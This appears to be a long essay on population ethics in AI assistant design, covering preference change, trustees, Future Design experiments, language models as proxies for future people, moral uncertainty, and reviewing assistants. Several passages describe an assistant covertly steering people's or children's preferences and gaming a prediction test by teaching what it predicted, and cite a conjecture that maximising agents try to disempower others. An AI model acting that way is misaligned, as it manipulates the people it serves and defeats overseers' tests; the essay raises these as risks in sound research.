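The designer could tell the assistant to judge each life by the preferences the person would have had without the lessons. Deplete with lessons then scores 135, and Conserve without lessons wins. But a person who never had the lessons would still have had some other upbringing that shaped their preferences. If advertising taught earlier children to want a standard of 12, it is unclear why 12 should be the baseline.

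### Asking people which changes are acceptable

Russell proposes that machines learn people's preferences about how their preferences change (p. 243). He wants them to learn which processes of change people accept, rather than which resulting preferences people want. Someone who wishes she wanted less cake already prefers a future with less cake, but can't act on that preference. A person might instead approve of travelling widely, joining a lively intellectual community or spending time alone to think, without knowing what she will want afterwards. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral, because nobody expects them to push preferences in a particular direction. He adds that neutrality isn't enough, since few people expect hitting themselves on the head to improve their preferences.

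This works reasonably well for Harriet, who can say in advance which experiences she would trust. A child born in 2100 can't, so the assistant has to ask people alive now how it should bring her up. If it asks them about results, they choose her preferences. They have much the same power, less directly, if it asks about processes, because they then choose the schools, books and rituals that will form her preferences. Roman parents, for example, could have sincerely approved of an education that included the arena.

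Neutral choices also become harder to find as machines get better at prediction. A parent may not know whether a year abroad will make a child more or less religious. An assistant that has followed millions of such children can probably predict the average effect, so the year abroad is not a neutral choice for the assistant. It could choose whichever respectable process led children to the preferences it favored, and parents would still think the education was open-minded.

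Asking the children once they have grown up is better than never asking, but their approval is weak evidence, because an upbringing that taught them to be content could easily have taught them to be grateful for it too. A more convincing check would be to give people from several different upbringings a detailed account of the alternatives, and see whether any one upbringing was also approved of by people who had not received it.

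Russell expects people to be tempted to go beyond travel and debate and use education to increase altruism and reduce sadism, pride and envy, but he urges "extreme caution" about deliberately engineering preferences on a global scale (p. 245). Even the most benign engineering could determine the assistant's advice in the energy example, because a small rise in present people's caring factor can switch the recommendation from Deplete to Grow. If an assistant caused that rise, it could truthfully report that it was only following people's preferences, even though it had chosen those preferences itself.

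### Leaving later people means and options

A designer who can't predict what later people will want can leave them things useful for almost any purpose, such as health, literacy, clean water and a stable climate. Jamison (2026), in *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, calls the choice of whose values to use a "base-year" problem. A policymaker can apply today's values to future lives or try to use the values people will hold by then. Since nobody can know those future values, one response is to act as a steward of later people's capacity for welfare, whatever they turn out to value.

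The assistant can favour flexibility on ordinary expected utility alone, without a special principle. Suppose the community can save in a flexible form that gives later people 7 each whatever they want, instead of 8 each only if their wants stay the same. The flexible savings are worth 30 more than Deplete in every generation, while Conserve's original savings are worth only 28 more in the first generation and less after that. Expected utility stops favouring flexibility if the assistant can steer wants, because it can then make sure that later people want whatever is left.

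Leaving future people flexible resources still requires someone to judge whether a wilderness, a cathedral or a large pension fund is worth passing on, and keeping one option open often closes another. A list of useful things also doesn't determine how many people should share them.

To show that the list serves future people and not the people who wrote it, the designer could ask people whose ways of life conflict, such as subsistence farmers, monks and city-dwellers, what they value, and keep only what they all name. The designer could also look at what earlier generations saved. If later people with different values still used it, the earlier generation probably chose well, a test that aqueducts would pass more easily than arenas.

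### Appointing a trustee

Another substitute is a person whose job is to speak for those who can't. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who advises public bodies, publishes recommendations and reviews the bodies' decisions but can't overrule them. An assistant could treat such an official's judgements as evidence about what future people would want.

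The difficulty is accountability. Jamison reports the philosopher Axel Gosseries's view that future generations are "voiceless" and "toothless", because they can neither authorise a representative nor punish one who fails them. Gosseries concludes that policy towards them is neither legitimate nor illegitimate, since the idea of democratic legitimacy doesn't apply. That seems too strong to me if it suggests that all trustees are equally good, but it does explain why good intentions and a public mandate aren't enough, since the mandate comes from living people, who can also cut the trustees' budget.

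It may be unclear whom the trustee represents. Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor find in *Defining future generations* that policy documents are surprisingly vague about who belongs to future generations. Children born next year and people born in 2300 may need different things, and a trustee who speaks for both can cite whichever group's needs support the policy under discussion.

Jamison would add "agent-specific experts", who use methods such as forecasting to estimate the interests of people who can't speak. To test such estimates, a trustee could publish predictions of what people will want in 10, 20 and 30 years, and later surveys could score them against a prediction that nothing will change. The trustee's disagreements with the government of the day would be the most informative. If later people usually sided with the government, the trustee would have represented a current political view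 with a longer time horizon.

### Asking people to speak from the future

Future Design, a research programme that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo began in Japan, briefly puts ordinary people in the trustee's role. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested it in *Negotiating with the future* with 180 students in 12 chains of five three-person groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. For the first group, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged.

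In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card that told them to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. Their own pay still came from the current group's money. Groups with such a spokesman chose the sustainable option B about twice as often as groups without one. The spokesmen also influenced the other members, 36 of 67 of whom favoured B by the end of the discussion, compared with 21 of 75 people in groups without a spokesman.

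A questionnaire identified people who tended to care about others' payoffs. The spokesman mattered most in groups with at least one member who did not. None of the nine such groups without a spokesman chose B, while 13 of the 21 with one did. When all three members tended to care about others' payoffs, the spokesman made little difference.

Kamijo and colleagues warn that students may have done what they thought their professors wanted, and that they could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room. The 60 decisions are also weaker evidence than 60 independent ones, because they came from only 12 chains, in which each group could read the earlier groups' choices on a whiteboard.

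Later versions had smaller effects. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran a similar game with 504 people in Dhaka and in villages in northern Bangladesh. They gave the spokesman a milder instruction, to think about the present group as well as later ones. The estimated effect was about 8 percentage points overall, too small to distinguish from chance.

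Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, removed the negotiation. Each of 42 people first imagined being in the next generation and requested a choice from the present one, then decided as a member of the present generation. Another 55 people decided without this step, and everyone faced 36 situations. The difference between the groups looks very secure if every choice counts as a separate observation, but it is only borderline when the comparison is between people (p = 0.072).

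| Study | Sustainable choices without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| Kamijo and colleagues, Japanese students | 7 of 25 groups (28%) | 21 of 35 groups (60%) |
| Shahrier and colleagues, Dhaka | 12 of 42 groups (29%) | 13 of 42 groups (31%) |
| Shahrier and colleagues, villages | 31 of 42 groups (74%) | 36 of 42 groups (86%) |
| Shahen and colleagues, individuals | 33.7% of choices | 44.5% of choices |

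Outside these games, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, surveyed people in Taiwan and had half of them imagine belonging to a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 per cent, though nobody had to pay the tax. They also describe an experiment in which the same technique did not increase willingness to donate to environmental organisations. Ghinna and Kotani (2025), in *Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs*, reviewed 119 papers on future generations and sustainability and found that few examined whether such effects last.

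Even a large and lasting effect wouldn't show that the spokesmen knew what future people want. Everybody in the games already knew that later groups wanted money, so the experiments measure how much people will give up for those who come after them. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) likewise describes the aim as activating people's ability to put future generations' happiness first. In the energy example, that means raising the caring factor c. This may be a good thing to do, but it is a mild form of preference engineering and doesn't change the estimates of later people's utilities.

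People also seem to imagine the future using materials from the present. *Instant Futures* reports an exercise in which Swiss psychology and education students invented near futures by combining pieces of their own lives, fiction they knew and current public concerns. United Nations University's *Future Design* suggests that older people often excel as imaginary future persons, while young participants typically mention new technology such as flying cars, although nobody can yet tell which group imagined 2050 more accurately.

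Spokesmen may also favour their own descendants. In two studies with a total of 3,174 participants, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* found that people made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to future members of their own group and more selfish ones when outsiders would benefit. One of the studies grouped people by Japanese or Chinese nationality. A Japanese spokesman for future people might therefore favour those who will be Japanese.

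A modified game could test whether spokesmen represent anyone but themselves. Later groups would receive goods instead of money and would have different tastes from the spokesmen, perhaps because they came from another country or age group. The spokesmen would predict what those groups would choose, and would pass only if their predictions were closer to the groups' actual choices than to the spokesmen's own preferences. Researchers could also start thirty-year versions now.

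### Using language models as spokesmen

Language models can play the same role more cheaply. In *Using AI Voice to Make Collective Decision Making* (2024), Scheuermann and Aristidou propose that generative AI act as a proxy for future generations, animals and the natural environment. They recognise that models are biased. According to Stanford PACS (2024), a research centre, their remedies are expert involvement, transparency and better public understanding of AI. These may well reduce bias against groups alive today, but the experts and the public also live in the present, so they may not notice when a model merely repeats assumptions they share.

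Related systems represent people who already exist. Fulay, Dimitrakopoulou and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that follows a policy discussion and uses simulated characters to raise perspectives missing from the room. On *HABERMOLT* (2026), a public platform, AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users. Users can correct their agents when they dislike what was said, and the designers assess the platform partly by revision. This check isn't available when an agent speaks in 2026 for someone who will be born in 2100.

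*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies a distinction from political theory to AI systems that represent people. A delegate repeats the preferences people have expressed, while a trustee reasons about their broader interests. An AI that speaks for future people has to be a trustee, because they haven't expressed any preferences for it to repeat. Much of its output will therefore depend on what its developers taught it about good reasoning and good lives.

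Models make measurable errors even when estimating the opinions of living people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared simulated answers with a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70 per cent of their real size. Models trained further to act as assistants exaggerated the differences to about twice their real size. It is also unclear whether a model reproduces the opinions of one period or a blend of several. A designer who asks for the opinions of 2100 might therefore get a mixture of opinions from 2010 and 2025, reworded to sound futuristic.

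Researchers could test how well a model predicts future preferences by using a period whose preferences are already known. They could train a model on texts written before 1930, ask it what people would want in 1980, and compare its answers with surveys from that decade. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, warn that models trained in the present may bring present knowledge and norms into simulations of earlier periods, and note that training only on old texts would in principle avoid this. To pass the test, the model would have to match the surveys more closely than the opinions of 1930 do, especially on subjects where opinion had changed a lot.

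A good result would show that some changes in preferences are predictable, though a model that correctly predicted the preferences of 1980 might still fail on those of 2080. We would also learn little from it about an assistant that can influence the preferences it is tested on. An assistant that helps to teach children could get a perfect score by teaching them to want what it predicted. The evidence has to come from people whose upbringing the assistant didn't affect, and there would be no such people if every school used the same assistant.

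## Act while the question is disputed

The community needs energy next year, whether or not anyone has settled how to compare populations by then. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) points out that even inaction is a choice here, so people have to choose before they know which rule is right. An assistant that postpones its advice leaves the community on its current plan.

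### Weighing the rules by probability

Greaves and Ord examine expected moral value, which treats doubt about moral rules like doubt about facts. An assistant using this approach multiplies each plan's score under each rule by the probability that the rule is correct, then adds up the results for each plan.

Suppose the designer gives probability p to the total rule and the rest to a rule that counts present people only. The two rules agree about what a unit of utility is worth to someone already alive, so the assistant can add their scores directly:

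- Deplete: 100 + 40p
- Conserve: 90 + 80p
- Grow: 90 + 90p

Grow beats Deplete once p exceeds 0.2, the same threshold as for a designer who is certain that later people count but gives them less weight.

If Grow leads to 30,000 later people instead of 30, each still with a utility of 3, its score becomes 90 + 90,000p, and it beats Deplete once p exceeds about 0.00011. The assistant would then recommend Grow even if its designer were 99.9 per cent sure that only present people count.

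This happens because the difference between the options on the total rule grows with the number of later people. On the other rule, Grow's disadvantage is the 10 units that present people lose, however many people follow them. Greaves and Ord show that the same thing happens with most rival rules. On the average rule, Grow's disadvantage is at most the fall in the average, which is always less than 5.5 here because Grow's later people have 3 each, while the total can rise without limit.

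Adding one person with a wellbeing of 3 to a population of 10 people at 9 lowers average wellbeing by about 0.55. If the population is 10 million, the average falls by less than a millionth. Total wellbeing rises by 3 in both cases. An assistant unsure whether to maximize the average or the total is therefore more willing to add such a person to a large population than to a small one, whereas the variable-value rule was designed to do the opposite.

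Greaves and Ord think the stakes of real decisions may already be high enough for this to matter. They imagine that present people could give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people per century, the total rule favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the present-people rule opposes it. The total rule then prevails even if it is only about 1 per cent as probable as its rival. For a programme that would eventually settle 100,000 planets, that threshold is about one in 100 million.

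Large numbers don't always favour growth, though. If the designer spreads probability over several critical levels, the assistant acts as if it were certain of their weighted average, so it counts added lives below that average as a loss. With half the probability on a level of 0 and half on a level of 8, it uses 4. The 30,000 people at 3 then count as a loss of 30,000, whereas they would count as a gain of 90,000 at a level of 0.

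Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that the total rule isn't the only one with unlimited stakes. Views that count later people's misery but not their happiness have them too. If one in 100 of the 30,000 people had a utility of −10, the total rule would count their generation as a gain of 86,100, and an asymmetric rule would count it as a loss of 3,000. The gain is 28.7 times the loss, and this ratio stays the same if the population grows another thousandfold, so the decision between these two rules again depends on how probable each one is.

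### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

Expected moral value brings back a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. With p at 0.001, the assistant would reject Deplete for a plan that gave present people 9 each and created just over a million people at 0.01 each. Greaves and Ord compare this with a case called Pascal's Mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. If you think there is any chance the promise is true, you can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

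In Pascal's mugging, most people would keep their wallet, but they also insure their homes against fires that have well under a 1 per cent chance of happening. Greaves and Ord conclude that any fix to expected value reasoning should affect only extreme cases. They think decisions about extinction and space settlement are closer to the insurance case, because an honest inquirer should probably give the total rule and related critical-level rules at least 1 per cent credence. They admit that someone could reasonably take their results as a reason to reject the method altogether.

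Records of past fires help insurers tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent risk, but nobody has similar records for population rules. Russell's doubts about whether such probabilities make sense matter less when the threshold is 0.2, because people can at least discuss whether a view deserves more than a one-in-five chance. When the threshold is 0.00011, the recommendation depends on a difference too small for any philosophical argument to establish.

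The rules also need a common scale. Suppose the total and average rules are equally likely. If the assistant averages their raw scores, Grow gets 92.25 and Conserve gets 89.25. But the designer could first multiply the average rule's scores by 20, so that one extra unit for each of 20 people counts the same under both rules. Conserve then gets 170 and Grow gets 135. Neither rule specifies the multiplier, so the designer has to supply another number that preferences don't provide.

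### Keeping one rule from deciding everything

The simplest alternative is to follow whichever rule is most probable. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) argues against this approach, which it calls My Favorite Theory. One weakness is that the answer depends on how the designer divides up the rules. Suppose the total rule has a probability of 40 per cent, the present-people rule 35 per cent and the average rule 25 per cent. The assistant recommends Grow. If the designer then splits the total rule into two versions, one with a critical level of 0 and the other 0.2, and assigns 20 per cent to each, the present-people rule becomes the most probable. The assistant now recommends Deplete, although both versions of the total rule still favour Grow.

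A designer could instead rescale each rule's scores so that its best plan gets 1 and its worst gets 0, which gives the rules equal influence when they are equally probable. If the designer assigns probability p to the total rule and the rest to the rule that counts only present people, Grow beats Deplete only if p is above 0.5. That threshold stays the same even if 30,000 people follow, so the size of the future population no longer dominates the choice.

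Adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. At p = 0.4 the assistant recommends Deplete. Suppose a fourth plan is added that leaves present people with 0 each and has no one born later. Both rules rank it last. After rescaling, the gap between Deplete and Grow shrinks under both rules, but it shrinks more under the present-people rule, so the assistant switches to Grow. Rescaling over all conceivable plans would prevent this, but that set is hard to specify. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a related method, variance voting, which equalises the variance of the scores instead of the distance from best to worst. Greaves and Ord say that large numbers can still dominate under some versions of this kind of rescaling.

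A designer could also limit the stakes. In Hendrycks's theory, newcomers who share only generic features with a community, such as biology and language, add value in proportion to M/(N + M), where N is the number of existing people and M the number of newcomers. With 10 existing people, 30 newcomers already bring this fraction to 0.75, and it stays below 1 however many newcomers there are. But if the designer gives the ordinary total rule even a small probability, its unlimited stakes will still dominate, even if another theory on the list has a limit.

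The limit therefore has to apply to every rule. With a limit of 100 units on the difference between any two plans, the 30,000-person version of Grow beats Deplete only when p exceeds about 0.09. But the assistant would then ignore any difference beyond the limit, so it would treat preventing a million miserable lives as equal to preventing a billion.

The designer could also imagine a parliament in which each rule has delegates in proportion to its probability. With the 40, 35 and 25 per cent used above, suppose the delegates vote on the energy plans in pairs:

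- Conserve beats Deplete by 65 to 35.
- Deplete beats Grow by 60 to 40.
- Grow beats Conserve by 40 to 25, because the delegates for present people are indifferent and abstain.

The votes form a cycle, so no plan beats all the others. Bargaining might do better, especially over many decisions. Delegates for the total rule could give way on energy in return for support on space settlement, which matters far more under their rule. But the result depends on what happens if talks fail. If the community follows Deplete by default, the delegates for present people already have their favourite plan and no reason to concede on energy.

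### An objective that leaves some comparisons open

All these methods aim to give the assistant a complete ranking. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems shouldn't have one. He says that weighted sums and moral parliaments don't escape the impossibility theorems. In his view, learning from people doesn't either, because supervisors who compare outcomes two at a time will express the same conflicting intuitions. He proposes two kinds of objective that incorporate this conflict.

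The first is a partial order, which lets the assistant judge one outcome better than another, judge them equal, or judge them incomparable. Existing systems usually take "I can't say" from a human to mean that the person doesn't know or doesn't mind. Eckersley adds that the person may be torn between aims that can't be traded off.

He proves that one incomparable pair is never enough to escape a cycle. In Parfit's earlier example, A+ seems no worse than A, B seems better than A+, and A seems better than B. The first two judgements together imply that B is better than A, so the assistant can't accept both and be unsure only about the third. It has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open.

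The second kind of objective gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any consistent ranking must contradict at least one judgement in a cycle, so the probabilities of each judgement being contradicted add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n judgements, at least one therefore has a 1/n chance or more of being wrong. For Parfit's three populations, this minimum is one in three, and more training data cannot reduce it.

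A partial order works well when the rules mostly agree. If the assistant ranks one plan above another only when the total and average rules both do, it can rank Conserve above Deplete but can't rank Grow against either. If the designer adds the present-people rule, which puts Deplete first, the assistant can't rank any of the three pairs. A designer who includes every respectable view to be fair may end up with an assistant that can't recommend any plan over another.

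Eckersley says an assistant could then do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the open options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He finds none of these ideal. Searching is probably the most useful for the energy community, since there may be a fourth plan that gives present people 10 each and later people 8. Random choice avoids favouring the same aim every time, but few communities would accept it for deciding how many children to have.

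With probabilities, the instruction can be more precise: the assistant takes the action most likely to be best if it leads the second by a set margin, and otherwise asks people. With the earlier probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, Grow leads Deplete by 5 points, so the assistant would ask if the margin were 10. Raising the number of later people to 30,000 doesn't change this, because the decision depends only on how likely each plan is to be best. For the same reason, the assistant could go ahead with a plan that was 60 per cent likely to be slightly better and 40 per cent likely to be a disaster. A designer would need to add a separate check on how bad the plan could be.

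Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly won't. The second claim can hold only if the uncertainty affects how the agent decides. An assistant that handles its doubts by maximising expected moral value is still maximising a single number, so it has as much reason to remove obstacles as any other maximiser.

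### Leaving the decision to people

Asking people is the natural choice for a machine built on Russell's principles, but his argument for it depends on how well people know the answer. In the hotel example, waiting for Harriet's answer was worth more than booking at once (18 against 10) because she knew whether she would like the hotel. Suppose she judges correctly only with probability q, whatever the hotel's value. Waiting is then worth 18q − 8(1 − q), which exceeds 10 only if q is above about 0.69. If she were guessing (q = 0.5), waiting would be worth 5.

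People have to live with decisions about population ethics and can change their minds about them. This is a better reason to ask them than their expertise, since they aren't obviously experts and it is unclear what would count as a correct answer. It also gives the assistant a reason to keep choices reversible, so that people who decide badly can choose again and people born later can revisit the choice.

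Whether a choice is reversible depends partly on the rule in dispute. If the community follows Conserve now, it could still have a larger generation later. On the total rule, those later births can make up for some of the postponed ones. On a view that gives each possible person a separate claim, they can't, because the 30 people who would have been born under Grow will never exist. Choosing Grow first is hard to reverse on any view, because those 30 people will already be alive.

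Delay also does harm. If the community follows Deplete while it deliberates, a generation lasts 40 years, and the plan's effects build up evenly, then half of Conserve's 30-unit advantage is lost after 20 years of discussion. The assistant should therefore recommend an interim plan instead of leaving the default in place. Conserve is a reasonable one because it leaves the most resources for whatever people decide. But recommending it already favors one side of the dispute, because present people give up something every year under Conserve.

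Waiting also changes which people will exist. If ending television broadcasts early changed the timing of thousands of conceptions, evening meetings about energy policy will change the timing of some too, so every way of pausing changes someone's prospects.

The main objection is that present people end up deciding for everyone. In a footnote, Eckersley worries that assistance games may already commit their designers to person-affecting views by pooling the preferences of existing agents, and could lead to what economists call a "dictatorship of the present". Deferring to people about the population rule gives the present generation the same power over the choice of rule. This seems unavoidable to me, because every other possible decision-maker is either a machine that living people designed or someone who doesn't exist yet. Designers could limit the damage by letting present people settle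 questions that their successors can reopen, and by requiring much wider agreement for any plan that permanently uses up a resource or creates people in large numbers.

Human approval can also lead to an outcome no one would have chosen. Eckersley warns that people miss important ethical principles and make chains of decisions with harmful results. The 43 small steps towards the Repugnant Conclusion are such a chain, and a committee might approve each of them. An assistant that asks for approval should therefore show people the result of repeating a policy many times, as well as its effects next year.

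### What tests of language models have measured

Many assistants are now language models, and their answers may reflect views about future people even if no designer chose a population rule for them. The closest published tests of this cover choices about charity, money or rescue rather than about creating people.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) includes the most relevant experiment. Its researchers asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 that made it choose between two fictional charities, one focused on future generations and one on people alive today. They then trained copies of the model on 6,000 short stories in which human characters argued for one priority or the other. Incidental details, such as a sweatshirt or a cup, linked each advocate to an elite or a less prestigious university.

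| Stories used in training | Future-focused answers to open questions | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour future generations | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour people alive today | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The original model favoured people alive today in both its open answers and its choice of charity. Training on stories with randomly assigned universities barely changed its open answers but more than quadrupled its chance of choosing the future-focused charity. A designer who tested only one of these formats would have misjudged how much the training had changed the model.

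Other tests measure how models value delayed money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 some months later. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount for each extra month shrinks as the delay grows. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard 27-item questionnaire and estimated a discount rate of 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini, against 0.013 for people in an earlier study. Under the usual formula, $100 due in 180 days is worth about $78 today at the models' rate and about $30 at the human rate. Patience about money shows little about concern for future people, because someone can save carefully for retirement and care nothing about what happens after their death.

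*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that, compared with ordinary people, models more strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone and more strongly reject harming some people to help others. An assistant with both attitudes might want to count later people equally but refuse to impose Conserve's burdens on present people. The benchmark doesn't test which attitude would prevail.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimates models' utilities for saving various beings. For Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, saving two humans scored 2.27, saving 60 scored 2.91 and saving one cockroach scored −2.16. Going from two people to 60 added far less than going from one cockroach to two people, which looks more like a variable-value rule than a total. But these utilities are for saving lives, not creating them, and the paper's main subject is a gap between the preferences researchers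 elicit from models and what the models do.

A model's answer can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the case. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o's apparent reluctance to sacrifice one person for several in the trolley problem came from safety refusals. When asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of "Should I…?", GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99 per cent of the time. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests whether five frontier models change their answers when a demographic detail in a dilemma is changed, such as "immigrant" instead of "citizen". A similar test could replace "people alive today" with "people who will be born in 2100".

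### Reviewing an assistant

A reviewer can infer which population rule an assistant is using from its answers to test cases. The online quiz *Population ethics is a big deal* uses questions based on Parfit's cases to show people which philosophical positions their answers fit. For the energy example, five cases are enough to distinguish the main rules. The table shows how an assistant using each rule would answer them.

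| Case | Total | Average | Critical level of 2 | Present people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, different people: Deplete or Conserve? | Conserve | Conserve | Conserve | Deplete |
| Add one person at 3 to 10 people at 9, at no cost to them | Better | Worse | Better | No difference |
| Add one person at −5 to 10 people at −10, at no cost to them | Worse | Better | Worse | No difference |
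| Conserve or Grow, before and after subtracting 1 from every utility | Grow, then Conserve | Conserve both times | Conserve both times | Tie both times |
| How many button-loving minds make Manufacture the best plan? | 12 | 13 | 12 | No number |

The reviewer should vary the numbers until the assistant's recommendation changes. In the first case, an assistant that gives later people a weight of w switches to Conserve once Conserve offers them more than 4 + 1/w each. If it switches at 6, it is giving them half weight. If it still recommends Deplete when Conserve offers them 800 each, it is probably counting only complaints or only present people.

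In the second case, the reviewer lowers the added person's utility until adding them is no longer an improvement. That happens at 0 under the total rule, at 2 under the critical-level rule and at 9 under the average rule. If everyone else's utility drops from 9 to 5, the average rule's threshold also drops to 5, while the other two thresholds stay the same. An assistant that judges adding a happy person to be neutral, but adding a miserable one to make things worse, is following the procreation asymmetry.

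Different views can lead to the same answer, though. A commenter on *Population ethics is a big deal* was inclined to count only people who are sure to exist, which would make adding a miserable person neutral. The commenter still judged the addition worse, because a small chance that possible people count broke the tie. An assistant that weighs several rules will break the tie the same way, so the reviewer should also test a case where preventing the miserable life places a small burden on existing people, and see how large the burden has to be before the answer changes.

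For the fourth case, the reviewer describes each life in both words and numbers, then lowers the numbers by 1 without changing the words. If the recommendation changes, the assistant has assumed that a score of zero marks a neutral life. If it doesn't, the reviewer should ask which of the described lives the assistant treats as neutral, since it may have chosen its own zero.

Each case needs several wordings, both open and forced-choice formats, and some tasks in which the assistant has to act, for example by drafting a budget. The reviewer then has to separate faults from disputes. Treating a miserable life as an improvement, or changing the recommendation when only the order of the options changes, is a fault for the designer to fix. These answers should send the decision back to people:

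- The recommendation changes when the zero point moves within the range that reasonable people accept.
- The assistant recommends a larger or smaller population, and the total and average rules disagree about it.
- It recommends creating minds whose wants somebody has designed, in any number.
- Its preferred plan closes off an option for good, and a rule with substantial support ranks that plan last.

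The assistant shouldn't refer a plan to people merely because it changes who is born. Nearly every recommendation does that, and people would soon approve the requests without reading them. If the same number of people will exist under every option, the assistant needs to refer the choice only when later people's lives would be much worse under the plan that present people prefer. When it does refer a decision, it should show people what each rule recommends and which number makes the difference, rather than asking them to approve a single recommendation.

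Designers should repeat the whole review after every round of training, even if the training is unrelated to population. Training GPT-4.1 on a few thousand stories about people in university sweatshirts changed which charity it preferred.
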